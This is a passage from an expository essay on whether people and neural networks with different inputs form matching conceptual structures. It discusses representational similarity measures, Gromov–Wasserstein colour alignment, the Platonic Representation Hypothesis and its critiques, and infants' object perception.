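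For each code, the researchers trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. The 627 samples gave 196,251 pairwise distances per network.

Networks that used the same code agreed closely, with correlations above 0.87. Networks also agreed across the real, binary and Gaussian codes, with correlations above 0.8, but these networks agreed somewhat less with the sequential ones.

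In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used only the real and sequential codes, this time with all 61 of the original intensities in the real code, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with networks of other sizes that used the same code. The correlation between networks with different codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause. But the same amount of training had been enough to produce similar arrangements in networks that shared a code, so the code itself probably still affected the arrangement.

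The result shows that two such spaces can be compared. It is weaker evidence that different senses lead to the same concepts, because three of the four "species" received the same measurements in different codes, like people with the same eyes but different optic nerves. Before any learning, the distances between samples in the real and Gaussian codes already had a correlation of nearly 1, and those in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both.

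The sequential code was almost uncorrelated with the others, but it hardly counts as a sense. The list was sorted by colour (115 reds, then 120 yellows, and so on), so a sample's number indicated its category and probably little else about its light. Any agreement between the sequential networks and the others must therefore have come largely from the five colour labels that all the networks learned.

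The labels alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose that two networks each group five equally large categories into five tight clusters, but arrange those clusters in unrelated ways. In each network, the distances between clusters average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between all their distances would still be about 0.83, because both networks have distances near zero for the same fifth of the pairs. Two networks can therefore have a correlation above 0.8 just because they sort the same things together, even if they disagree on whether purple is closer to blue or to green.

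Townsend's own experiments help to separate these possibilities because they examine relations between categories as well as within them. Some networks trained to recognise faces classified them accurately but arranged the categories differently from one another, and the arrangements did not always match what people would regard as facial similarity. Networks trained on several colour tasks developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgments of colour. This is probably because the light from coloured samples varies continuously from one category to the next, whereas people's names impose no order on their faces. Shared labels can make networks form the same groups, but whether the networks also relate those groups in the same way seems to depend on the input and the task.

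### Whether the same arrangement means the same content

Fodor and Lepore were not persuaded by the colour networks and replied that Churchland had confused neural space with semantic space. The dimensions of a neural space are the activations of neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties that a person attributes to things, such as being heavy or alive. Finding similar patterns of activity in two brains doesn't show that the patterns have similar contents without an argument connecting activity to content.

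One of their examples concerns the concept of a rock. Suppose one person places rocks only on scales from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. A second person gives rocks the same values on those scales, but also has a scale for how animate things are, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet the two hardly seem to have similar concepts of a rock.

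The example works against Churchland's suggestion of comparing two spaces by fitting the smaller inside the larger. It works less well against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses all the dimensions. The second person's belief would shorten the distance from rocks to turtles and other living things, so the correlation would fall if the test included enough living things. But Fodor and Lepore's general point remains, since even colours and musical tones can have matching distances. Laakso and Cottrell needed a link to the world to pair the activation patterns, which they had because they knew which sample had caused each one.

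Churchland had also come to accept that causal links to the world give the dimensions their content. Fodor and Lepore asked why such links couldn't also give every concept its content directly. If a dimension is about redness because red things affect it, a concept could be about dogs because dogs affect it, and its position along the dimensions would not be needed to explain its content. Whether structure can determine what a concept refers to is a larger question about grounding.

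They also argued that similarity is the wrong relation for a theory of meaning, even if someone can measure it. Being in a deathbed coma is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Similarity doesn't carry over when people combine concepts, and it doesn't explain preferences well. Someone who wants a diamond may have no interest in an imitation, however similar. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on connectionism, James Garson accepts that measures like Laakso and Cottrell's can compare networks with different structures. But he doubts that similarity alone could support a traditional theory of meaning, which has to derive the truth conditions of sentences from their parts.

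People who compare machines with humans may not need a complete theory of meaning, because they often want to know only which of a machine's states, if any, corresponds to a particular human concept. Everyday communication seems to require a similar match between people's concepts. Two people can discuss mushrooms even if one believes they grow from seeds and the other knows they grow from spores.

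### Matching concepts by their relations

Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, showed that a program can find corresponding concepts in two systems using only the distances between concepts within each system. It needs no information about what any concept means. Correspondence in their sense is stricter than similarity. One person's concept of an alligator may be similar to another's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not correspond if the second person's concept of an alligator plays a role closer to that of the first person's.

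The program, called ABSURDIST, keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every possible pairing of a concept in system A with a concept in system B. The scores start near 0.5, and the program updates them repeatedly according to the quantity

*N* = *αE* + *βR* − *χI*

A score rises when *N* is positive and falls when it is negative. *R* measures how well the two concepts' distances to other concepts agree. For two distances *d* and *d*′, the agreement is *e* raised to the power −|*d* − *d*′|, which is 1 when they are equal and falls as the gap between them grows. The program gives more weight to distances that involve concepts it has already begun to pair. *I* lowers the score when either concept is also strongly paired with a different concept. *E* is evidence from outside the two systems, such as a shared name. Setting *α* to 0 excluded it from the first simulations.

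To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane to form system A, then copied them with small random shifts to form system B. With shifts of 0.3%, the program matched every concept correctly in fewer than half the trials when each system had three concepts, in 74% when each had five, and in 92% when each had fifteen. More concepts create more opportunities for error, but they also give each concept a more distinctive set of distances. The method works well only when the two structures are very similar. With shifts of 0.6%, the program matched all fifteen concepts in only 17% of trials. Two people's concepts, let alone a person's and a machine's, surely differ by more than that, although real systems also have far more than fifteen concepts.

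Without outside evidence, the program found 31% of the individual matches between fifteen-concept systems at the 0.6% level. Goldstone and Rogosky then supplied one correct match, which would have raised the figure to at most 35.6% if it had not helped the program find others. The actual increase was much larger, because each secure match makes its neighbours easier to identify. In another simulation, the program did better with a mixture of internal and external evidence than with either alone. A person and a robot with different sensors might therefore align many of their concepts after agreeing on only a few, for instance by pointing at the same objects.

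ABSURDIST avoids the circularity in Fodor and Lepore's objection because it doesn't need to determine whether two dimensions mean the same thing. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledged that the program can match one person's concept of a mushroom to another's but connects neither concept to mushrooms. An outside observer could use it to translate between two systems without knowing what either was about.

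### Matching colours without their names

Both RSA and Laakso and Cottrell's measure assume in advance which items correspond. A researcher comparing two people's colour judgments, for example, pairs one person's response to a red patch with the other's response to the same patch. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, object that the same patch might not produce the same experience in both people, so a comparison of experiences should not assume that it does.

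Three colours show what difference the assumption makes. Suppose that Ann and Ben judge how different each pair looks:

| Pair | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 1 | 3 |
| red and blue | 4 | 4 |
| orange and blue | 3 | 1 |

Ann and Ben have the same colour structure, but the red and blue patches have swapped positions. If we pair Ann's red with Ben's blue, Ann's blue with Ben's red, and orange with orange, every distance agrees exactly, so the total squared mismatch is 0. Pairing the colours by name gives a mismatch of (1 − 3)² + (4 − 4)² + (3 − 1)² = 8 and a correlation of only 0.14, which wrongly suggests that the two structures are very different.

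*Gromov–Wasserstein alignment* searches for the pairing with the least mismatch. In the notation of *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, it looks for the set of weights Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j* in one system, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between items *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight that the method gives to matching *i* with *k*. The sum runs over every combination of two items from each system. The method can represent uncertainty by dividing an item's weight among several partners. The researchers look at the colour names only after the search, to check whether red was matched with red.

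Kawakita and colleagues applied this to 93 colours. Online participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale. The analysis included 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind and whose screening test answers were consistent with this. Most of the colour-blind group probably had some form of red–green deficiency. Each person judged only a small share of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time to estimate a group's colour structure.

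They could not test every pairing, since 93 colours allow more than 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matches. They ran the search 200 times with different settings and starting points, kept the result with the least mismatch, and repeated the whole comparison for 20 random pairs of groups. The correlations in the table come from one example of each comparison, and the other figures are averages over the 20:

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances, colours paired by name | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is among the best five |
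|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of colour vision, the pattern of similarities was distinctive enough to identify most colours at least roughly. Matching between the two kinds almost completely failed, despite a correlation of 0.66, which would often count as good agreement. Kawakita and colleagues think this is because reds and greens lie close together in the atypical groups' structure and far apart in the typical groups', while the rest of the arrangement is similar.

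They also ran simulations in which the correlation was always about 0.7, but the share of correct matches ranged from nearly all to no better than chance. A high RSA score between a machine and a person therefore doesn't guarantee that we can tell from structure alone which of the machine's states corresponds to red. Two structures can also match only partly. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared people's visual judgments of materials with their verbal descriptions and found that the two structures matched by broad category but not item by item.

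The colour study shows less about individuals than its title suggests. Pooling judgments from 128 people could hide someone whose colours differed from everyone else's, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, fitted a separate three-dimensional space to each participant's judgments of 58 colours and found individual differences that a group average would conceal. Participants in the larger study used their own screens, and all were native English speakers. Some of the agreement may come from what they knew about colours and colour words, not only from how the colours looked.

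### Inverted colours and symmetry

Ben's case is a simple example of an old thought experiment, the *inverted spectrum*. Allen's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* describes the philosopher John Locke's version, in which a tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both have learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so their words do not reveal the difference.

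Ben's judgments do reveal the inversion, because the structure is lopsided. Orange is closer to red than to blue, so swapping red and blue changes which of them is close to orange. An inversion in such a structure produces a good match between colours with different names. Kawakita and colleagues found no such pattern between their typical groups, since the correct colour was nearly always among the five best matches. This is evidence against a widespread inversion, but not against a rare one that pooling would hide.

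The method cannot detect an inversion if the structure is symmetrical. Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order at the corners of a square, with neighbours 1 apart and opposite corners about 1.41 apart. If red and green swap places, every distance remains the same. A person with these colours swapped would give the same similarity judgments as everyone else, and the original and swapped pairings would both have a mismatch of 0. *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness* (2017) states the general rule that any two matchings that preserve all the specified relations can differ only by a symmetry of the structure.

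Human colour space seems less regular than a square. If it had a strong symmetry between red and green, the label-free search should often have matched reds with greens, even in groups with typical vision. Adding more relations can also break a symmetry. For instance, if people judge red to be warmer than green, swapping the two no longer preserves every relation, provided the warmth is part of the experience and not just something they have learned about red things.

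If a structure has no symmetry, only one perfect match is possible between Ann's colours and another person's, but the matched experiences could still differ in quality, as long as they differed throughout. Allen argues that someone who sees red differently might see every other colour differently as well, with all the relations unchanged. He takes the research to rest on the hypothesis that people have identical experiences if their experiences have the same structure. The paper makes the weaker claim that a shared structure is necessary for shared experience but not sufficient. Kawakita and colleagues mention that some large language models produce colour similarities that align with those of people with typical vision, but they do not conclude that the models see colours.

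The argument that shared structure is necessary for a match is more convincing, and it gives comparisons between different sensors a practical use. In one of Goldstone and Rogosky's examples, system A had three concepts and system B had seven, three of them in the same arrangement as A's. The program paired those three and left the other four unpaired. Similarly, a machine with only a single-wavelength laser scanner could have concepts of shape arranged much like a person's but no states to pair with the person's concepts of red and green.

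## Do networks trained on images, sound and text converge on the same representation?

Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks had at most ten hidden units and all learned the same five labels. Today's large networks have thousands of units in a layer, and many train on a single kind of input, such as photographs or written text, with no shared labels. Some researchers think these networks are still coming to place the same things near one another. If so, differences between sensors would matter less as networks improve.

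### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, goals and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the shared representation corresponds to the things that cast them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the work began in early 2023, when Minyoung Huh was a graduate student in Phillip Isola's lab. Researchers knew then that larger networks did better at many tasks, but they didn't know why.

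The mathematical part of the argument concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough data, such a network gives observations *a* and *b* a similarity that equals the following quantity, apart from a constant:

log [ P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*) ]

P(*a*) is how often *a* occurs overall, and P(*a* | *b*) is how often it occurs close to *b*. Suppose cups appear in 5% of all observations but in 20% of those close to a saucer. The ratio is 4, and the similarity is its natural logarithm, about 1.4. If cups are as common near ladders as elsewhere, the ratio is 1 and the similarity is 0.

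Suppose that a camera produces a different image for every possible event, and a writer produces a different sentence for each. Any two images then occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and the same is true of the sentences. A network trained on the images and another trained on the sentences will learn the same similarities, even though neither has received the other's input.

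Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument strictly holds only for observations that lose no information, and real sensors do lose information. A laser scanner that can't distinguish red from green, for example, can't show that red cups turn up near red saucers. Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and an image can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that agreement between two networks has a limit that depends on how much information their inputs share and on each network's capacity. They leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

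Ordinary networks differ from these idealised learners, so Huh and colleagues also give three reasons why training should make their representations converge. Fewer representations can support many tasks than one. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to get close to it. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to increase with size. The first reason fits Akbarinia's finding that networks trained for different single tasks arranged colours differently, since a network that had to perform all those tasks would have fewer arrangements available. By the same reasoning, systems built for one narrow task need not converge. Huh and colleagues also concede that convergence could have a social cause, because researchers often want systems to resemble people.

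In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun proved a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by relating the representations of two views. The proof assumes that the modalities agree on which states of the world count as a related pair, that training is ideal, and that sensors give every state a distinct observation. The paper's conclusion acknowledges that real modalities lose information. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) soon challenged a proof of this kind. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but argues that the Platonic framing doesn't follow from the mathematics, which concerns only relations.

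Huh and colleagues' own evidence came from existing networks. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. But the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers left open whether that was a strong result.

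### Counting shared neighbours

The score of 0.16 measures *mutual nearest-neighbour agreement*. For each item, the researcher lists the *k* items closest to it in network A and the *k* items closest to it in network B, and finds what fraction of the two lists is the same. The score is the average of this fraction over all *n* items:

agreement = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

*N*ᴬ(*i*) is the set of item *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in A, *N*ᴮ(*i*) is the corresponding set in B, and the vertical bars count the items the two sets share. When the networks have different modalities, each item is a picture paired with its caption. The vision model receives the picture, and the language model receives the caption.

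Suppose that two networks each have a single unit, with these activations for five items, and that *k* is 2:

| Item | Image network | Text network | Two nearest in images | Two nearest in text | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0 | 0 | mug, bowl | mug, stool | 1 of 2 |
| mug | 1 | 1 | cup, bowl | cup, stool | 1 of 2 |
| bowl | 3 | 6 | mug, cup | stool, ladder | 0 of 2 |
| stool | 7 | 4 | bowl, ladder | bowl, mug | 1 of 2 |
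| ladder | 12 | 9 | stool, bowl | bowl, stool | 2 of 2 |

The fractions are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the average agreement is 0.5. This is exactly what chance would produce, because each item has four possible neighbours and a random choice of two would on average include half of the right ones. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1).

The result also depends on *k*. With one neighbour instead of two, the cup, the mug and the stool each have the same nearest neighbour across the networks, so the score is 0.6, well above the chance level of 0.25. With four neighbours, each list contains every other item, so the score is 1 whatever the networks represent.

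Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses the distances between items, whereas this measure uses only which items are closest. Squaring every distance in one network would not change the score, but it would usually change an ordinary correlation between the distances.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their chance level was 10/1,023, or slightly under 0.01. A score of 0.16 means a picture and its caption had, on average, between one and two of their ten neighbours in common. The two networks were clearly related, but most of the neighbours differed between them.

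### Agreement by chance

Other measures have a less obvious chance level. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), one of the most common, compares two networks' complete tables of pairwise similarities, as RSA compares their distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on CKA even when they are unrelated.

One cause is width, the number of units in a layer. In a very wide layer, unrelated items tend to lie about equally far apart, so each item is strongly similar only to itself. Two tables with this pattern look alike whatever the networks represent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the average CKA for randomly paired items as √(*d*ᴬ*d*ᴮ)/(*n* − 1), where *d*ᴬ and *d*ᴮ are the numbers of dimensions the two representations effectively use. For 1,024 items, that is about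 0.10 if both networks use 100 dimensions and 0.39 if both use 400. The chance level for neighbours doesn't depend on width.

Depth can separately raise the reported similarity between networks. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

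Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs. They match each picture with a random caption, compare all the layers again and record the highest score. After many shuffles, they take as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the results exceed. Real scores below the threshold count as 0, and the rest become

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 therefore becomes about 0.14, while a perfect score remains 1.

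Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 combinations of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. For neighbour agreement, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so even the distances to near neighbours did not match across networks. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on distances or overall geometry, and called this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

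Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Suppose a network represents each thing as a sum of a few attributes. For a cup, these might be that it is hollow, is ceramic and has a handle. Two networks might agree on which attributes apply but weight them differently. A cup and a mug share so many attributes that they remain neighbours under almost any weighting, but the distance from a cup to a ladder depends heavily on the weights. As evidence, the researchers extracted attribute-like features from various models and found that these usually agreed better across images and text than the original activations did.

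Two later studies question whether overall geometry fails to converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because they ignored lengths when comparing nearby links but counted them when comparing overall geometry. The new study measured overall structure without lengths by finding each network's *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every item. In the table, the image network's tree is cup–mug–bowl–stool–ladder and the text network's is cup–mug–stool–bowl–ladder. They share two of their four links, cup–mug and bowl–stool. In real vision and language models, agreement between trees also survived shuffling and generally grew with the models' ability, but it weakened when the lengths had to match as well.

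Spanning trees depend partly on nearest neighbours, because a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Both of the shared links in the example are of this kind, and Shi and colleagues found that the same was true of about 88% of the shared links in real image–text comparisons. They also found that the correction can remove or even reverse a trend in CKA, because the threshold tends to rise with the effective dimensions of the widest layers. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and agreement from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, agreement still rose with size. The evidence for shared neighbours is therefore sound, but it remains unclear whether overall geometry also converges.

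### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Even the agreement about neighbours may be cruder than it sounds. In a collection of 1,024 varied pictures, a photograph of a particular car may have only a few other vehicles for company. A vision model and a language model can both choose those vehicles just because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding more pictures and captions:

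| Size of collection | Agreement with ten neighbours | Agreement with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

As the collection grew, each model found closer matches, but the two models usually chose different ones. The vision model might choose another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model might choose a caption about the same make of car.

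The score of 0.008 is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. But two identical representations would agree at every scale. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much of their agreement in the larger collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so a crowded collection doesn't prevent agreement in general.

Vision and language models agreed about as well on a collection of 15 million items as on one of 1,024 when the number of neighbours compared was kept at 1% of the collection (150,000 and about 10, respectively). The models seem to share broad categories, such as vehicles or buildings, much more than the finer order within them.

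Missing information could explain this, since most captions leave out nearly everything in the picture. Koepke and colleagues therefore compared models on ImageNet photographs with machine-written descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions improved agreement, but the improvement stopped at about 100 to 250 words. The researchers then compared image–text agreement with the agreement between two good vision models, which they treated as a ceiling:

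| Measure | Image–text agreement as a share of the image–image ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs together | 51–58% |
| RSA, within single categories | 77–85% |

The two measures differ because CKA gives the most weight to the largest differences between items, while the rank-based RSA uses the full order of distances. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions of variation in each model, RSA between images and text was 0.75. It fell to 0.55 as they restored the rest. The weaker directions carried some signal, since adding them improved a reduced model's match with its own full representation.

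For this reason, Koepke and colleagues use Uexküll's term to describe the models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, in contrast to Plato's single reality. Images and text support many of the same broad distinctions, but each also has its own structure, which longer descriptions don't remove. The overlap may be more detailed than their summary suggests, because image–text agreement within single categories reached about four-fifths of the ceiling. That would be surprising if the models shared only the categories themselves.

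Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues disagree mainly about whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 represent local structure. Gröger and colleagues say they do. Koepke and colleagues reply that 1% of a varied collection is a coarse grouping, and that truly local agreement falls sharply in larger collections. In their view, the local agreement that survived shuffling and the global agreement that mostly disappeared are two measurements of the same rough overlap. Shi and colleagues add that keeping ten neighbours while enlarging the collection moves the comparison to shorter distances, which explains at least part of the fall. This fits Koepke and colleagues' interpretation, because they wanted to test agreement at short distances. Koepke and colleagues have the stronger case on this point, since Gröger and colleagues tested only the smaller collection.

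The two groups' results also differ on whether agreement will keep rising as language models improve, as Huh and colleagues predicted. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones departed from the earlier models' trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length.

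Using better captions, Herbst and colleagues also found neighbour agreement above 0.3 between vision and language models, roughly twice Huh and colleagues' figure. This exceeded the agreement between the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to place pictures and their captions together. But two models of the same modality reached about 0.5, and the study used only 1,024 pairs at a time. The results support a continuing trend towards convergence in coarse structure, but they don't resolve the disagreement in finer structure.

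### Sound, video and three-dimensional shape

Most of this research compares photographs with text describing them. If sensors determine how far representations can converge, other kinds of input should be a harder test of convergence.

Koepke and colleagues repeated their experiment with a video network and an audio network, comparing each with a language model that received the captions. As with photographs, agreement on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours fell as the collection grew, up to 100,000 items, while agreement on the nearest 1% of items stayed level. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video network, but no more with the audio network.

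The audio result may reflect the recordings' very short captions more than the microphones. Short captions limit agreement for photographs too. A caption such as "a dog barks" leaves out the pitch, the rhythm and the size of the room. Earlier work cited by Huh and colleagues found that a linear transformation could roughly align audio networks with language models. Such a transformation can stretch or ignore dimensions, so two networks can be aligned this way even if the distances between items are very different in each.

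Video differs less from photography, because it still comes from a camera. Gröger et al. compared video networks of four sizes with language models. Neighbour agreement rose with the language model's ability only for the two larger video networks. The two smaller ones seemed to limit agreement whichever language model they were compared with. You et al. found that video and text agreed better on which items were linked than on the distances between them.

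Three-dimensional data have received less attention. Koepke and colleagues cite a study by Hadgi and colleagues, who found weaker agreement between text and networks trained only on 3D data, unless they carefully selected part of each representation. One would expect a partial match, since a description of a cup may mention its colour, its material and the coffee in it, which a point cloud often leaves out. Overall, the experiments provide the least evidence where sensors differ most, and little on radar or thermal cameras.

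### Matching without paired examples

All the comparisons so far rely on knowing which caption belongs to which picture. A more demanding test is to find the pairs without this information. If two networks' representations have the same structure, it should be possible to match them from that structure alone, as Kawakita and colleagues did with people's colour judgments.

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a network produces for a whole input, such as a sentence. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes vec2vec, a program that learned to translate one text network's embeddings into another's without receiving any text that both networks had processed. In one case, the translated embedding was closest to the right text's embedding 99% of the time, in batches of about 8,000 texts. A comparison method based on optimal transport, the family of methods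 that includes Gromov–Wasserstein alignment, almost never succeeded.

This shows that two text networks can have very similar structures even when their embeddings look unrelated. Both networks received text, so the result leaves open whether sensors make a difference.

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, attempted the same between images and language. In many cases across four datasets, they matched pictures with words better than chance without any paired examples. They also built an image classifier that worked to some extent without any labelled pictures. But their method included a way of choosing problems on which a good match was likely. As Koepke and colleagues note, the tests also used small, tidy datasets such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, each with 100 categories. Telling 100 categories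 apart requires mainly the coarse structure that images and text are known to share, and is much easier than finding one caption among millions.

The method seems to need some known pairs to match individual items. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish between matching two networks' overall distributions and matching the representations of each item. A program could match the distributions by mapping all the pictures onto the region that the captions occupy, but still give each picture the wrong caption. This is roughly what happened with embeddings from real models when the researchers used no pairs. When they supplied pairs for as little as 1% of the data, they recovered the matches between individual items. This agrees with Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations, in which one known match made many others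 easier to find.

### What training adds

If convergence comes from learning about the world, trained networks should be more alike than untrained ones. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found the opposite for language models. They gave 14 models the same 800 reasoning problems and compared their activations, then did the same with versions whose weights were still random:

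| | CKA | Agreement with five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Width could inflate the CKA scores but not the neighbour scores, whose chance level was below 0.01. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to the models' shared transformer architecture. Even with random weights, a transformer combines the words of its input in a fixed way, so two problems with similar wording probably end up close together in any of the models. Training then makes the models less similar, as each develops its own way of processing the text.

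The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception. Under the hypothesis, we would expect more agreement where the models represent the world correctly. A shared architecture and similar training text can therefore make models agree without converging on the truth.

This makes untrained networks an important control. Shuffling the pairs tests whether two networks are related, but not whether they learned the relation. Architecture is less likely to explain agreement between images and text, because nothing in a random network connects a photograph of a cup with the word "cup". That agreement has to come mostly from training data, which may reflect human choices as well as the world, because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the labels.

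In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) show how much the labels may contribute. They used 19 image classifiers that had learned 1,000 categories from photographs, without any text. For each category, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increased the classifier's score for it. In 23 language models, they calculated the direction that most increased the model's tendency to produce each word.

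Murphy and Brostow then looked for a rotation that would turn the language model's directions into the classifier's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can work only if the two sets of directions have a similar shape. They fitted the rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. If it works, adding the rotated direction for a word such as "elephant" to the classifier's activations should raise the classifier's score for elephants.

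It did so on average in all 437 combinations of a classifier and a language model, and the method also worked from classifiers to language models. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the transferred direction changed the receiving network's behavior. But the effect was only 20–23% as large as the effect of the network's own direction. About two-thirds of it also extended to related categories, so the directions carried more information about the general category than about the specific one.

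The result did not extend to DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models trained without labels. Their activations somewhat resemble those of language models, but Murphy and Brostow found no match in these directions when they added a simple classifier. The networks that matched had learned categories people had already named, so in those networks, at least, some of the structure shared with language probably came from human choices about where one category ends and another begins.

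## Do machines divide the world into objects as people do?

Nearly every comparison so far has used items that a person had already singled out, such as a colour sample, a captioned picture or a category name. A camera delivers only pixels, and a laser scanner only points. To represent a cup, a machine has to group some of those pixels or points as one object, separate from the rest, and it may group them differently than a person would.

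### What people count as an object

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke studied how infants draw this line before they know most kinds of object or any names for them. Spelke (1994) describes three principles that guide infants' reasoning about physical things:

- *Cohesion*: a moving object stays connected and keeps its boundaries. A cup doesn't fall apart as it moves or merge with the table.
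- *Continuity*: a moving object follows exactly one connected path. The path has no gaps, and two objects never occupy the same place at the same time, a constraint known as *solidity*.
- *Contact*: objects affect one another's motion only when they touch.

Persistence out of sight follows from continuity, because an object whose path has no gaps must still exist while it is behind a screen. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) propose a broader principle of persistence, under which infants should also be surprised if a red ball goes behind a screen and comes out blue. Spelke's principles rule out vanishing and breaking apart, but not a change of colour. Because Spelke's principles do not depend on how a thing looks, a system without eyes could in principle follow them too.

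In an experiment by Kellman and Spelke (1983), four-month-olds watched a rod move behind a block that covered its middle. Infants look less at a display as it becomes familiar and longer at something new. When their interest had dropped, the researchers removed the block and showed them either a complete rod or two short rods with a gap between them. Both displays fitted what the infants had seen, but the infants looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had perceived the visible ends as parts of one object. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989) explain this by motion, arguing that infants perceive surfaces as one object if the surfaces move rigidly together and as separate objects if they move relative to one another.

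The same principle applies to touch. In *Effects of Motion and Figural Goodness on Haptic Object Perception in Infancy*, Streri and Spelke (1989) gave four-month-olds a ring to hold in each hand, out of view. The two rings moved rigidly together. The infants later looked at connected and separate rings, and their looking times suggested that they had felt a single object, even when the rings differed in weight, texture and shape. Senses as different as sight and touch can therefore lead to the same division into objects, at least in a brain that has both.

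### Which features belong together

Suppose a network has four units, which respond to red, blue, cups and bowls anywhere in a picture. A red cup beside a blue bowl activates all four, and so does a blue cup beside a red bowl. The network can't tell the two scenes apart, even though it detects every feature. Working out which features belong to the same thing is the *binding problem*.

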